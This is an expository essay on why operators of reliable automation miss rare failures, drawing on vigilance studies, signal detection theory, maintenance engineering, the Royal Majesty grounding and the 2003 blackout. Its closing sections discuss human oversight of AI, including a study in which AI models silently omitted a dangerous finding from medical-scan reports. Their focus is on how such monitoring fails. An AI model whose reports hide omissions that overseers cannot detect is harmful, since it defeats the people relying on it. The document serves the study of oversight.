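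In the first half of the session, the typical volunteer's mind was wandering in 40% of reports under both manual control and automation. In the second half, the figure stayed at 40% under manual control but rose to 80% with automation. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that the volunteers had learned by then that the automation was reliable and so paid less attention. Six people are too few to establish that, and in 2018 the same researchers reported that mind-wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was. The increase in their first experiment may have come from having nothing to decide, which would happen with an unreliable machine too.

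In most studies the time on watch and the wait between events are hard to separate. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) varied them independently in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve people supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle. The autopilot made clear changes to the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, and participants had to judge whether each change followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, with short and long gaps throughout the session.

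After a long gap, participants moved their eyes less and held each gaze slightly longer, which the researchers interpret as disengagement from the task. As the session went on, their blinks became longer and more frequent, and their gazes shorter, which the researchers interpret as reduced vigilance. The effect of a long gap was small. The fitted model implies about 10% fewer eye movements after the longest gap than after the shortest, and responses about a quarter of a second slower.

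Participants judged about 90% of the changes correctly, and neither long gaps nor time on the task reduced that figure. Their responses did not slow over the 90 minutes either, so the only evidence of falling vigilance comes from their eyes. However, the researchers left out changes to which a participant did not respond at all, and attention may have lapsed most at those moments. They also tested whether eye movements could predict a slow response. The best prediction was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is far too inaccurate for an alarm that warns of an inattentive operator.

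Fatigue on watch doesn't fully explain what happened on the Royal Majesty either. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments use signals that appear briefly, whereas a medical scan stays in view until the reader moves on. The letters "DR" likewise stayed on the ship's receiver for more than 33 hours. Officers came on watch fresh several times in that period, but none of them acted on the letters.

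### Rare targets

People also miss rare things even when they are looking for them and have unlimited time. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search for targets in cluttered images somewhat like those on an airport X-ray screen. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the effect in many other tasks, including spotting road hazards and reading mammograms, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes. Training does not remove it. Radiologists and airport security officers show it too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

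In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people who looked for tools among pictures of toys, food, clothing and birds. Among the ten who worked under the ordinary rules, the miss rate rose from 10% to 31% and the false alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.06% when tools went from appearing in half of the images to 2%.

In signal detection theory, sensitivity is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Sensitivity was about 3.7 for both common tools (1.28 + 2.46) and rare tools (0.50 + 3.24), so people could still tell a tool from a bird as well as before. The criterion, which is minus half the sum of the two z values, rose from 0.59 to 1.37. This suggests that people needed more evidence before they would report a tool. These figures are approximate because they use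 group averages.

Their stricter criterion reduced the total number of errors. With 20 tools in every 1,000 images, the original error rates would have produced about two misses and seven false alarms. The new rates produced about six misses and fewer than one false alarm. That would be an improvement if both kinds of error were equally serious, but for an airport, missing a gun is much worse than searching a harmless bag.

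*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern: rarity made people's criterion much stricter but did not reliably change their sensitivity. The true shift in criterion is probably somewhat smaller than the paper's estimate, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results.

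Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was no target. The operator of a reliable machine may get similar feedback, since every use that ends without trouble seems to confirm that there was nothing to find. The comparison is imperfect because people in an experiment also learn about their misses, but a silent failure gives the operator no such feedback.

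The misses could have explanations other than a stricter criterion. Fleck and Mitroff allowed the other ten people in their experiment to press a key if they realized that their previous answer was wrong. These corrections reduced their misses from 27% of the rare tools to 10%, the same rate as for tools that appeared in a tenth of the images. They had seen many of the tools but had already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. The average response took less than three seconds, so this may not apply to a radiologist who spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* also casts some doubt on the criterion account, since people in its experiments missed more targets when targets were rare but did not raise fewer false alarms. However, they raised very few to begin with, so the number had little room to fall.

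Most of the conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2 to 5% of images, but many machines fail far less often. The little evidence from lower rates is discouraging. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Making rare targets more valuable helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, though rarity still affected their searches more than reward did.

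These experiments showed participants every image and required an answer to each. In a real job, an operator can also miss a failure by not looking at the display. The rarity of failures therefore probably causes misses both by making operators look less often and by making them less likely to report a fault when they do look.

### Learning from a short run of successes

Operators seldom know how often their machine fails, so they have to judge from experience, and recent experience is usually a small sample. If a machine fails in 1% of uses and each use is independent, the chance of no failures in the last 20 uses is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

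An operator who judged by the last 20 uses would therefore conclude 82% of the time that the failure rate was zero. The other 18% of the time, the sample would contain at least one failure, and the operator would estimate the rate at 5% or more. These estimates average exactly 1%, the true rate, so the method is unbiased, even though most of the estimates are too low. The operator would need 69 uses for an even chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 300 for a 95% chance.

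Twenty good results are also weak evidence that a system is reliable. A machine that failed one time in seven would still get through 20 uses without a failure about 5% of the time. If some failures are silent, the record looks even better than it should. Only 34% of Foroughi's participants caught the automation's one miss, and an operator who noticed failures at that rate would see a clean record in 93% of 20-use samples.

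People who learn from experience often act as though rare outcomes were rarer than they are. The evidence for this is good, but most of it comes from simple choices between gambles. The radiologists in Dratsch's study followed many wrong suggestions after an opening run of correct ones. They may have been learning from a small sample, but the study had no comparison group that started without that run.

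Telling people how common a target really is may not be enough to correct the expectations they form from experience. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that these expectations affect a search differently from those people get from instructions. Fleck and Mitroff warned their participants that tools would generally be very rare and that they should resist the habit of answering "absent", but those who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of the rare tools.

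### Which causes act together

A reliable machine triggers several of these causes at once. The operator has usually seen no recent failures, so he expects none and turns his attention to other work. He then misses some of the failures that do occur, so as far as he knows there have still been none. His trust in the machine may also rise, but the cycle would continue even if it didn't. Less competing work would help with one part of this cycle, as would a record of failures on other people's machines, which would give the operator a larger sample than his own experience.

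Neither would do much for an operator who looks at the right reading but doesn't use it. That operator needs a reason to work out what the reading means, such as having to make a diagnosis before seeing the machine's. If operators miss faults because their criterion for reporting one is too strict, more practice at recognizing faults is unlikely to help, because they can already tell faults from normal readings. Making targets seem more common might help, which is one reason airports add images of threats to baggage scans.

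Overloaded and underoccupied operators need different help even when they miss the same thing. Kennedy and colleagues had participants fly the landing a second time, after they answered a questionnaire about whether they had seen anything on or above the runway. This time a small plane flew across the runway. Among people with full automation, the number who missed the intruder fell from 17 of 20 to 9, and they rated the second landing as more mentally demanding than the first. Among people flying by hand, it fell only from 15 to 14. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the questionnaire seems to have helped mainly the people who had attention to spare.

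The rival explanations for why attention fades during a long watch lead to conflicting advice. An operator whose attention is exhausted needs a rest, while one who is bored needs more to do. A manager who knows only that an operator missed a fault two hours into a watch cannot tell which remedy would help.

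## Is it a mistake to check a reliable system less often?

The researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator with several tasks should rarely check a system that rarely fails, because each check delays his other tasks. He will miss some failures that begin and end between checks, as he would on any schedule short of constant watching, so missing one doesn't prove that he was complacent. On their account, he is complacent only if he checks less often than the best possible schedule requires. Checking more often than that is also a mistake, because it takes time from tasks that need it more.

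Most experiments on complacency measured only what people missed, but people can miss malfunctions even when they check the gauges sensibly. Suppose that each malfunction in a flight simulation stays on the gauges for ten seconds, and that the other tasks leave time for one look every 30 seconds. A sensible operator would catch a third of the malfunctions, so the 33% catch rate in the 1993 experiment doesn't by itself show that people were complacent. But people whose automated routine varied in reliability caught 82%, which is harder to explain by a lack of time. They had the same three tasks, so the job did leave time for more looking, unless they neglected the steering and the fuel to do it.

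### How often to look at a dial

A researcher who calls a checking rate too low has to know the best rate. The usual starting point is John Senders's 1960s work applying the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem from communications engineering. According to the theorem, reconstructing a signal from separate samples requires a sampling rate of at least twice the signal's bandwidth, which is roughly the frequency of its fastest movements. If a pointer swings back and forth at most once every ten seconds, an operator therefore has to look at it at least every five seconds.

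Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, recount Senders's experiments. In the first, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, where W is the dial's bandwidth in cycles a second. This is close to the 2W that the sampling theorem requires. In later experiments with six dials, the rate was about 0.18 + 0.61W, which rises much less steeply with bandwidth. People needed to look at the slowest dial, with a bandwidth of 0.03, every 17 seconds, but they looked about every five. They needed to look at the fastest, at 0.48, about once a second, but they looked every two seconds. One explanation is that people forgot what the slow dials showed and looked again to remind themselves.

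Eisma and colleagues then showed six dials to 86 students and got nearly the same line. They recorded the pointers along with the students' eye movements, which Senders could not do, and found that people do not look on a fixed schedule. The students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked less at fast dials when the dials were in the corners of the screen.

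People roughly match how often they look at a display to how much it changes, which supports Moray and Inagaki's view that neglecting a steady display can be orderly behaviour. But the sampling theorem does not give the best rate for checking a machine that almost never fails, because it is about reconstructing a continuous signal, and a fault is a single event. Taken literally, it would mean checking a machine that fails once a year only twice a year.

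How long a fault takes to do harm matters more. Eisma's students caught 31% of the crossings on the slowest dial, compared with at least 47% on every other dial, although they looked at it more often than the theorem requires. They had to press the key within half a second of the crossing, and looking every few seconds is not often enough for that. The Royal Majesty's fault was detectable for more than 33 hours. Actually comparing the two position receivers once per watch would probably have exposed it, but the officers did not do even that.

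Sampling theory also leaves out the stakes. In a later model by Carbonell, the risk from each instrument is the harm that would result if it passed its limit, multiplied by the chance that it has done so since the last look, and the operator should look next at the instrument with the greatest risk. Jokinen et al. (2021), in *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation*, similarly describe drivers as weighing the probable consequences of switching tasks rather than following fixed rules. But drivers find out quickly when they have looked away for too long, because the car starts to drift, while someone who neglects a reliable machine may get no such feedback for months.

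In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) measured how efficiently people divided their looking in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They compared the patterns of participants in earlier research with the most efficient possible pattern, which was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but they improved with time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with the idea that complacency caused the poor monitoring.

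Their argument counts against one version of that idea, in which growing trust erodes the habit of checking, because the cost should then have risen. The participants still didn't check in the best way, since their pattern had a higher cost than necessary, and they may have looked too little, too much or at the wrong moments. The model also raises a problem for Moray and Inagaki, because a reliable machine needs fewer checks only if the best pattern depends on reliability. The model's results depend heavily on the costs that the modeller chooses. Manzey's group avoided this difficulty by using a task in which the researchers knew exactly which readings a full check required.

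### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Some critics would drop the word "complacency". Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, a common-sense notion about the mind that passes for a scientific explanation. An investigator who concludes that a crew missed a fault because they were complacent has replaced one label with another without breaking it down into anything measurable. Dekker and Hollnagel add that no evidence could refute such an explanation, and that people soon apply it to situations it was never meant for.

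Accident reports give them some support. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, lists reports that mention complacency in connection with a police helicopter's flight into worsening weather and the death of a soldier parachuting for sport. Neither has much to do with watching an automated system. The article also quotes a 1981 definition that traces complacency to experience, training and knowledge, which ought to prevent accidents. That definition could explain almost any mistake by a trained crew.

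The label "complacency" also tends to put the blame on the operator. Moray and Inagaki, quoted by Aerossurance, warned that complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Dekker lists complacency among the names investigators give to human error, which he regards as a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the objection to the habit of treating people as components of a work system, a mechanical analogy they trace to Newton and the French physician La Mettrie. Under that analogy, an operator who misses a fault looks like a defective part, whatever the rest of the system demanded of them.

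In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three related concepts that the critics had attacked: trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on around you. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signs and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from performance, so evidence can prove claims about them wrong. The finding that trust predicts monitoring only weakly supports their argument, because it shows that evidence can count against claims about trust.

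However, complacency is not one of the three, and whether it deserves the same defence depends on how researchers measure it. If the only evidence of complacency is the missed failure, Dekker and Hollnagel are right that complacency explains nothing. If researchers count an operator's checks and compare them with an independent standard, they can test whether the operator was complacent. That would also meet much of the critics' demand that the field study what people do and rely less on guesses about their states of mind.

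In a 2012 paper described by Aerossurance, the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones proposes asking whether the person failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. This is more useful than asking whether he was complacent, because the answers call for different remedies. Better information may help someone who underestimates the chance of a fault, but it will do little for someone who knows the odds and has decided that checking is not worth the trouble.

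### What a check is worth

Sometimes checking really isn't worth the trouble. A check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that an undiscovered failure is present, d is the chance that the check finds it in time, L is the loss that finding it avoids, and c is the cost of checking, including whatever the operator neglects meanwhile. Suppose that p is 1 in 1,000, d is 0.5, L is $10,000 and c is $2. The check is worth $5 on average, so the operator should make it. If p is 1 in 5,000, it is worth only $1 and he should skip it. The two sides are equal when p is 1 in 2,500.

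By this formula, some routines that look diligent are worthless. The Royal Majesty's hourly chart plot had a d of zero for a GPS fault, so it had no value as a check for one, however likely the fault was. The grounding cost about $7 million. If comparing the GPS position with Loran-C took $2 of an officer's time and had a 90% chance of exposing the fault, the comparison would have paid for itself at any p above about 1 in 3 million. Most undetected GPS faults would not put a ship aground, but even if only one in a hundred did, the threshold would have been about 1 in 30,000.

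Reliability is a reason to check a system less often, but seldom a reason to stop, because each skipped check makes the next one more valuable. A fault that has gone unnoticed stays in place while new ones can arise. If a machine develops a fault on one day in 5,000 and the other figures are as before, a daily check is worth $1 and costs $2. After three days without a check, the chance that the machine has a fault has risen to about 3 in 5,000 and the check is worth $3, provided that any fault has not yet done its damage.

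Operators and their employers may also disagree about L, the size of the loss. Passengers and owners bear most of the loss from a shipwreck, while the officer on watch does all the tedious checking. If he counts only a tenth of a $10,000 loss as his own, the check that was worth $5 is worth 50 cents to him, and skipping it is reasonable for him but not for them. Telling him to be more careful doesn't increase his share of the loss or make checking less tedious.

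### What a clean record proves

Applying the formula requires an estimate of p, the fraction of uses in which the machine fails, but an operator usually knows only that nothing has gone wrong so far. If uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a run this long without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

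Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read of an operation with no complications, and gave it for n above 30. A hundred clean uses are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%, and a thousand with 0.3%. Very short records need the exact formula. At Bessacarr, near Doncaster, a team of track workers had a near miss with a train in May 2015. According to Aerossurance, they had earlier walked back along the line without trouble while trains were running, and assumed they could do the same after lunch. After a single uneventful walk, the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound on the risk of 95%.

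In the example above, an operator may skip the check when p is below 1 in 2,500. To establish that with 95% confidence, he needs about 7,500 uses that he is sure were free of failures. If his checks find only half of the failures, he needs 15,000 uses in which they find none. Once he stops checking, he learns only of failures that are obvious without a check.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic, not a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism beyond the stated 5%, and that comparing a bound for one option with an ordinary estimate for another gives incoherent results. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback consider how prior knowledge should affect the estimate when nobody has seen a failure. Suppose an operator knows that similar machines fail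 about once in 1,000 uses, and gives this as much weight as 1,000 uses of his own. Twenty clean uses should then move his estimate only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,020. He has no reason to fear the 14% failure rate that the exact bound allows, or to conclude that his machine is more reliable than similar ones.

Both methods assume that the next use will resemble the earlier ones. A GPS receiver's record with a sound antenna cable is poor evidence of how the ship's autopilot will behave if the cable fails. A software update, a new supplier or an unusual job can make much of a long record irrelevant, and the operator may not know that anything has changed.

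### When a whole organization relaxes

Organizations also misread clean records. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when a group departs from its own safety standards, suffers no harm, and comes to treat the departure as normal. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up soon after launch in January 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. The shuttle returned safely each time, and engineers and managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk.

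The shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew. Even if all those flights had been alike, that record was compatible with a loss rate as high as 12%, and the morning of the 25th launch was much colder than any before it. The record also included several damaged seals. Checking a machine less often may be reasonable when it has shown no sign of trouble, but NASA had seen such signs and treated the safe returns as evidence against them.

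The process is hard to notice from inside. Dekker explains in *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'* that when an organization changes its idea of what is normal, what it counts as bad news can change too. If every departure is hurried, nobody reports a hurried one. A group can then keep the same view of a risk even as the warning signs get worse.

People who succeed also don't learn how close they came to failing. Gruber points out in *Decision making in avalanche terrain* that people will, on average, ski a slope with a 1 in 20 chance of an avalanche 19 times without incident, even though that risk is far above the accepted level. Others who watch them get down safely may lose faith in the rules. In a workplace, a new employee who sees colleagues skip a check without harm learns the shorter routine as the normal one, and the next person to save time will shorten it further.

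The security researcher Johann Rehberger sees the same process in companies that let language models take consequential actions on untrusted input. He describes organizations that drop human oversight because "it worked last time" and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*). They can't rely on the 3/n rule, because an attacker will choose conditions in which the system fails.

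### A larger share of fewer failures

Even when people check too little, better automation may leave them safer. Suppose an old machine fails 100 times a year and its operators miss 60 of those failures. A better machine fails once a year, and its operators, who have almost stopped checking, miss 90% of failures, an average of 0.9 a year. An experiment that measured catch rates would show a drop from 40% to 10%, even though about 59 fewer failures a year go unnoticed.

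If operators miss 60 of a system's 100 failures, an improvement that cuts failures by more than 40% must reduce the number they miss, even if they stop checking altogether, because fewer than 60 failures remain. With a smaller improvement, they can miss more failures than before. If failures fall from 100 to 70 and the share missed rises to 90%, operators miss 63, three more than before the improvement.

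A large improvement in reliability can make matters worse only if something besides inattention changes. If missed failures fall from 60 a year to 0.9, each would have to do about 67 times as much harm to cancel the gain. At $1,000 each, the old machine's missed failures cost $60,000 a year. If each missed failure of the new machine costs $100,000, the average is $90,000 a year, and in most years the company will lose either nothing or $100,000. The gain also disappears if people use the better machine about 67 times as often, which is quite possible when it is cheap.

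Failures can become more harmful because people stop preparing for them. In *The valley of medium reliability*, Cook observes that households with frequent power cuts keep candles and flashlights, and that hospitals, where a power cut could be disastrous, have backup supplies. The people most at risk have a supply good enough that they make no preparations, but would be in serious trouble without it. Cook argues that safety can therefore fall as reliability improves and recover only when failures become extremely rare. He thinks GPS went through a stage when it was good enough for people to trust it but not yet reliable enough to deserve that trust. His evidence is a set of everyday examples, which show that this drop in safety can happen but not how common it is.

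The failures that remain may also be worse. Engineers can most easily remove frequent, obvious faults, so a larger proportion of the remaining ones are unusual and silent. A navigator who plots positions by hand regularly makes small mistakes and corrects most of them at the next plot. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver made far fewer errors, but one grew to 17 nautical miles.

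## What is missed by waiting for an unusual noise?

Many car owners see a mechanic only when the car makes an unfamiliar noise. Similarly, operators often leave reliable automation alone until something seems wrong. Maintenance engineers have worked out that this policy is sensible for a machine mainly when its faults give a sign early enough for someone to act.

### When it is safe to wait

Much of this work comes from the airlines. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, Nowlan and Heap (1978) set out the method their employer, United Airlines, used to decide which aircraft parts mechanics should inspect and how often. Under this method, mechanics left a part alone until it failed if the crew was sure to notice the failure, the failure had no direct effect on safety, and no inspection or scheduled replacement was worth its cost. Tens of thousands of parts on a complex aircraft meet these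 conditions.

Engineers call this running to failure. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Guidance Notes on Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (2004) give the example of a pressure gauge on a cooling-water pipe that also has a remote gauge. If the first gauge breaks, the crew can read the other. Nowlan and Heap add that work on a complex system can introduce new faults, so leaving a reliable machine alone can avoid faults as well as save the operator's time.

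The people running a machine notice many of its failures. Over ten months of 1975, flight crews on a fleet of Boeing 747s made about two thirds of the failure reports that came from outside the maintenance base. The rest included faults that mechanics found before a part stopped working and failures that a crew would not normally notice. The true share that crews missed may have been larger, because the count leaves out any failures that nobody found.

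### Finding a fault before the machine stops

Nowlan and Heap distinguish a functional failure, in which a part can no longer do its job, from a potential failure, a physical condition showing that a functional failure is imminent. A tyre worn to a certain depth is a potential failure, and mechanics can replace it before further wear ruins the casing. Inspecting for potential failures works only if mechanics can detect the decline, they know exactly what condition to look for, and the time between that condition and the functional failure is fairly consistent.

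The shipping guide calls this delay the P–F interval. It runs from point P, when someone could first detect the fault, to point F, when the part stops working. If the interval is six months and mechanics inspect every month, they have at least five months for the repair, even if the fault becomes detectable just after an inspection. If they inspected once a year, about half of all faults would appear and end in failure between inspections.

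The guide recommends leaving no more than half the P–F interval between inspections, so that at least two fall within this warning period. If two inspections each have an independent 80% chance of finding the fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.2², or 96%.

An unusual noise often comes late in the interval. Noria Corporation's *Warning Signs of a Bearing Failure* describes four stages of bearing failure. In the first, instruments can pick up signals at 250 to 350 kilohertz, more than ten times the highest frequency a person can hear. In the second, the bearing starts to ring at 500 to 2,000 hertz, which people can hear but can easily miss over the sound of a running machine. By the third, the bearing is also noticeably hotter.

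Suppose an instrument can detect a fault six weeks before the bearing seizes, but a person can hear it only in the last two days. A weekly check with the instrument gives at least five weeks' notice. A weekly visit by someone who only listens would miss about five faults in seven. Someone who works beside the machine all day would catch many more, because they don't have to remember to inspect it, but would still have at most two days to arrange a repair.

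Some faults make no noise that the operator could hear. An aircraft engine with loose turbine blades runs normally, so the crew has no reason to suspect a fault until the blades come off. Mechanics find the loose blades by turning the turbine slowly and feeling them with a probe. On one type of engine, they also listened at the tail for broken bolts rolling around inside while someone turned the fan half a rotation at a time. The rattle was a useful warning only because someone stopped the engine and listened for it. An engine with up to three broken bolts could stay in service, and one with four or more needed an internal examination within 75 hours.

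Inspections may also have to become more frequent as damage grows. Mechanics examined one set of vanes in a 747's engine every 600 hours while the damage was slight, then every 200 hours and later every 75 as burning spread. When the burning came close to a vane's front edge, they let the engine run for at most 30 more hours.

### Failures that show only when the device is needed

A smoke detector with a dead sensor is silent, and so is a working one when there is no smoke. Nowlan and Heap call a function hidden if the crew would not notice its loss during normal duties. An aircraft engine's fire detector runs all the time but gives no indication if it stops working, and the fire extinguisher does nothing until there is a fire. Anyone who waits for a sign of failure may not find out that either has failed until there is a fire.

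A hidden failure does no immediate harm, but it removes the protection against a second failure. Nowlan and Heap consider two items that each have a 1% chance of failing on any flight. If both work at takeoff, both will fail on about one flight in 10,000. If one has already failed without anyone noticing, the crew will be left with neither on one flight in 100.

The remedy is to test the device on a schedule, and a short calculation shows how often. Let M be the device's mean life and T the time between tests. If T is much shorter than M, the chance that the device fails between two tests is about T/M. A failure is equally likely at any moment in that period, so on average the device has been dead for half of it, T/2, when the next test finds the fault. The expected dead time per period is therefore (T/M) × (T/2). Dividing by T gives the fraction of time for which the device is unavailable:

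unavailability = T/(2M)

T = 2 × tolerated unavailability × M

For a smoke detector with a mean life of 10 years and a tolerated unavailability of 1%, the test interval T is 2 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.2 years, so the owner should test it every 73 days. If the owner tested it only once a year, it would not be working about 5% of the time.

These percentages are long-run averages. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, convert an unavailability of 0.27% into about 118 hours of downtime over five years. The owner of the smoke detector can expect it to be dead about once every ten years, for five weeks. How much unavailability to tolerate depends on how often people need the device. If a house has a fire once in 50 years, a detector that is dead 1% of the time will miss a fire about once in 5,000 years. With yearly tests, the figure is about once in 1,000 years.

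According to the American Bureau of Shipping, the formula holds only if the failure rate is constant, tests and repairs are quick, and the test interval is below about a tenth of the mean life. The formula is still close somewhat beyond that limit. For a device with a mean life of 2,000 hours, tested every 500 hours, Nowlan and Heap estimated 89% availability, and the formula gives 87.5%.

It is less realistic to assume that every test finds every fault. *Imperfect Inspection of a System With Unrevealed Failure*, by Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade, models protective systems whose inspections can give a wrong result. If each test had an even chance of revealing the smoke detector's fault, the fault would last one extra test period on average. The mean dead time would rise from T/2 to 3T/2, and the unavailability from 1% to 3%. A test button that sounds the horn without checking the sensor will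 never reveal a dead sensor.

For this reason the shipping guide tells crews to test a protective system as a whole rather than one component at a time. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty would have passed a test of the alarm alone. Unplugging the GPS antenna while the ship was moving, safely away from hazards, would have tested the whole system and shown the crew that the alarm stayed silent.

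### The alarm failure before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, costing the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. The trouble began in Ohio, where operators at the utility FirstEnergy worked for almost an hour and a half without working alarms before they reported the problem to the company's computer staff.

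According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the last valid alarm reached the control room at 14:14. The alarm software then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had no alarm to signal that the alarm system had failed. Most of the computer system was still collecting correct readings, so the operators could have checked the power lines by going through their displays one by one, but they did not know they needed to.

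At 14:27 a high-voltage line disconnected and came back into service. A neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about it five minutes later. The FirstEnergy operator had seen no alarm and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed. A backup server took over the stalled program and also failed at 14:54. Both failures triggered automatic messages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the control room.

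The operators had other clues. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. The pens on several paper charts drew flat lines because they were repeating the last reading, and the investigators found no indication that any operator noticed. At 15:08 the computer staff restarted the main server and confirmed that all its programs were running. They believed they had solved the problem, but the alarm system was still frozen, and they didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming through.

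Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, and each loss put more load on the remaining lines. At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff that the alarms were not working. A full restart would have fixed them, but the operators would have lost their other computer functions during the restart, and they now considered the power system too precarious for that. The blackout began a few minutes after 16:00.

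The operators had taken the lack of alarms as evidence that the system was healthy, and so discounted callers who knew it was not. The second officer of the Royal Majesty had discounted his lookouts' reports in much the same way. The computer staff made a different mistake by testing the parts of the alarm system without testing whether an alarm reached anyone.

With a routine test alarm every ten minutes, the control room could have discovered the failure by about 14:25, some 40 minutes before the first of the three lines shut down. But someone would have had to notice that the test alarm was missing. A second computer is better suited to noticing this than a busy operator, although it too can fail silently.

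The alarm failure alone does not explain the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American electricity industry's reliability body, traces the causes to the decisions of people and organizations. FirstEnergy had let trees grow until one touched a power line. Its alarm software had also failed before, although the company said it had never seen this kind of failure. The company therefore had some reason to plan for its alarms failing silently.

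### Noticing things when they break

The philosopher Martin Heidegger described a general form of this habit in *Being and Time* (1927). A carpenter using a good hammer thinks about the work and hardly notices the hammer until it breaks or goes missing. In 1996 Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder applied a similar idea to infrastructure after studying a computer system for biologists. One of the features they used to define infrastructure is that it becomes visible when it breaks down.

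Pendergrast and Pendergrast similarly argue in *AI Maintenance as Care, Respect, and Guardianship* that people forget maintenance until its absence causes trouble. One of their examples is the 2018 Camp Fire in California, which killed 85 people. A faulty transmission line probably started it, and investigators found that the utility PG&E had failed for years to inspect and maintain its lines properly.

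Heidegger's example of a hammer breaking in a carpenter's hand leaves out hidden failures. A breakdown draws attention only when it interrupts something a person is trying to do. The broken hammer stops the carpenter's work, but FirstEnergy's alarm software was no more noticeable after it broke than before. When a protective device fails, it may not interrupt anything until the emergency it was meant to prevent.

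### Where the comparison with AI fails

An operator who waits for an AI system to behave strangely can miss hidden failures, just as the owner of a smoke detector can. But AI systems differ from machines in ways that make some of the engineers' remedies harder to apply.

An AI system's error can look like good work. A worn bearing eventually shakes or overheats, but a written answer can be fluent and seem complete while leaving out the most important fact. Code written by AI agents can also contain defects that give no warning. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 constructed descriptions of medical scans, each mentioning a lung nodule and a separate dangerous finding, such as air trapped around a collapsed lung.

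When Shin asked four AI models to report every significant finding, they almost always mentioned the dangerous one. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Yet 91% of these responses completed the requested work-up. A doctor who read only the response would usually have found a competent answer and no hint that anything was missing.

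One objection is that the models were following instructions. That is fair for another of Shin's conditions, in which he told the models to mention only the nodule and all four left out the dangerous finding every time. It is less convincing for the ordinary request, which did not rule out mentioning other findings. Shin replies that people in experiments on inattentional blindness also miss things because of their assigned task. In either case, the operator cannot tell from the report that anything was left out.

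AI errors also do not always worsen gradually. Mechanics can inspect a vane more often as it burns, because minor damage usually comes before major damage. Shin looked for a similar progression by asking the models between zero and three specific questions about the nodule. The models always reported the dangerous finding when asked no specific questions, but almost never did when asked one. More questions did not steadily lower the reporting rate. With three, Haiku's rate rose back to 88%, while the OpenAI models' rate stayed at zero. Adding one question produced almost the full effect, so there was no stage of minor errors in which an inspector could have caught the problem.

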